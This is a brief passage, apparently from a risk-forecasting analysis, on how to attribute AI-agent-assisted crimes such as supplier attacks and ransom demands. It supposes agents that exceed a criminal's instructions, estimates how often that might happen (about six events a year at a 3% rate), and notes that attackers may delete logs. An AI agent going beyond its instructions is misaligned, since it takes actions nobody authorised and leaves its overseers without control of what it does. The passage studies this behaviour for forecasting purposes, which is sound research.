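| Attacking the suppliers | Nobody | Agent | How often agents exceed their instructions |
| Demanding a ransom | Criminal | Both | Success rate of people with AI |

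This is the most serious of the three objections because it defeats any scheme that puts each event in only one of two categories. Recording the stages separately answers it, but investigators need detailed logs, which an attacker may have deleted.

Forecasters also need tests of how often agents exceed their instructions while following a criminal's orders, and such tests are still scarce. If 200 criminals a year each delegated one attack to an agent, and the agent exceeded its instructions in 3% of the attacks, there would be about six such events a year. The 3% would have to come from these tests rather than from tests of ordinary work, because an agent that has already accepted one harmful order may be more likely to exceed its instructions.
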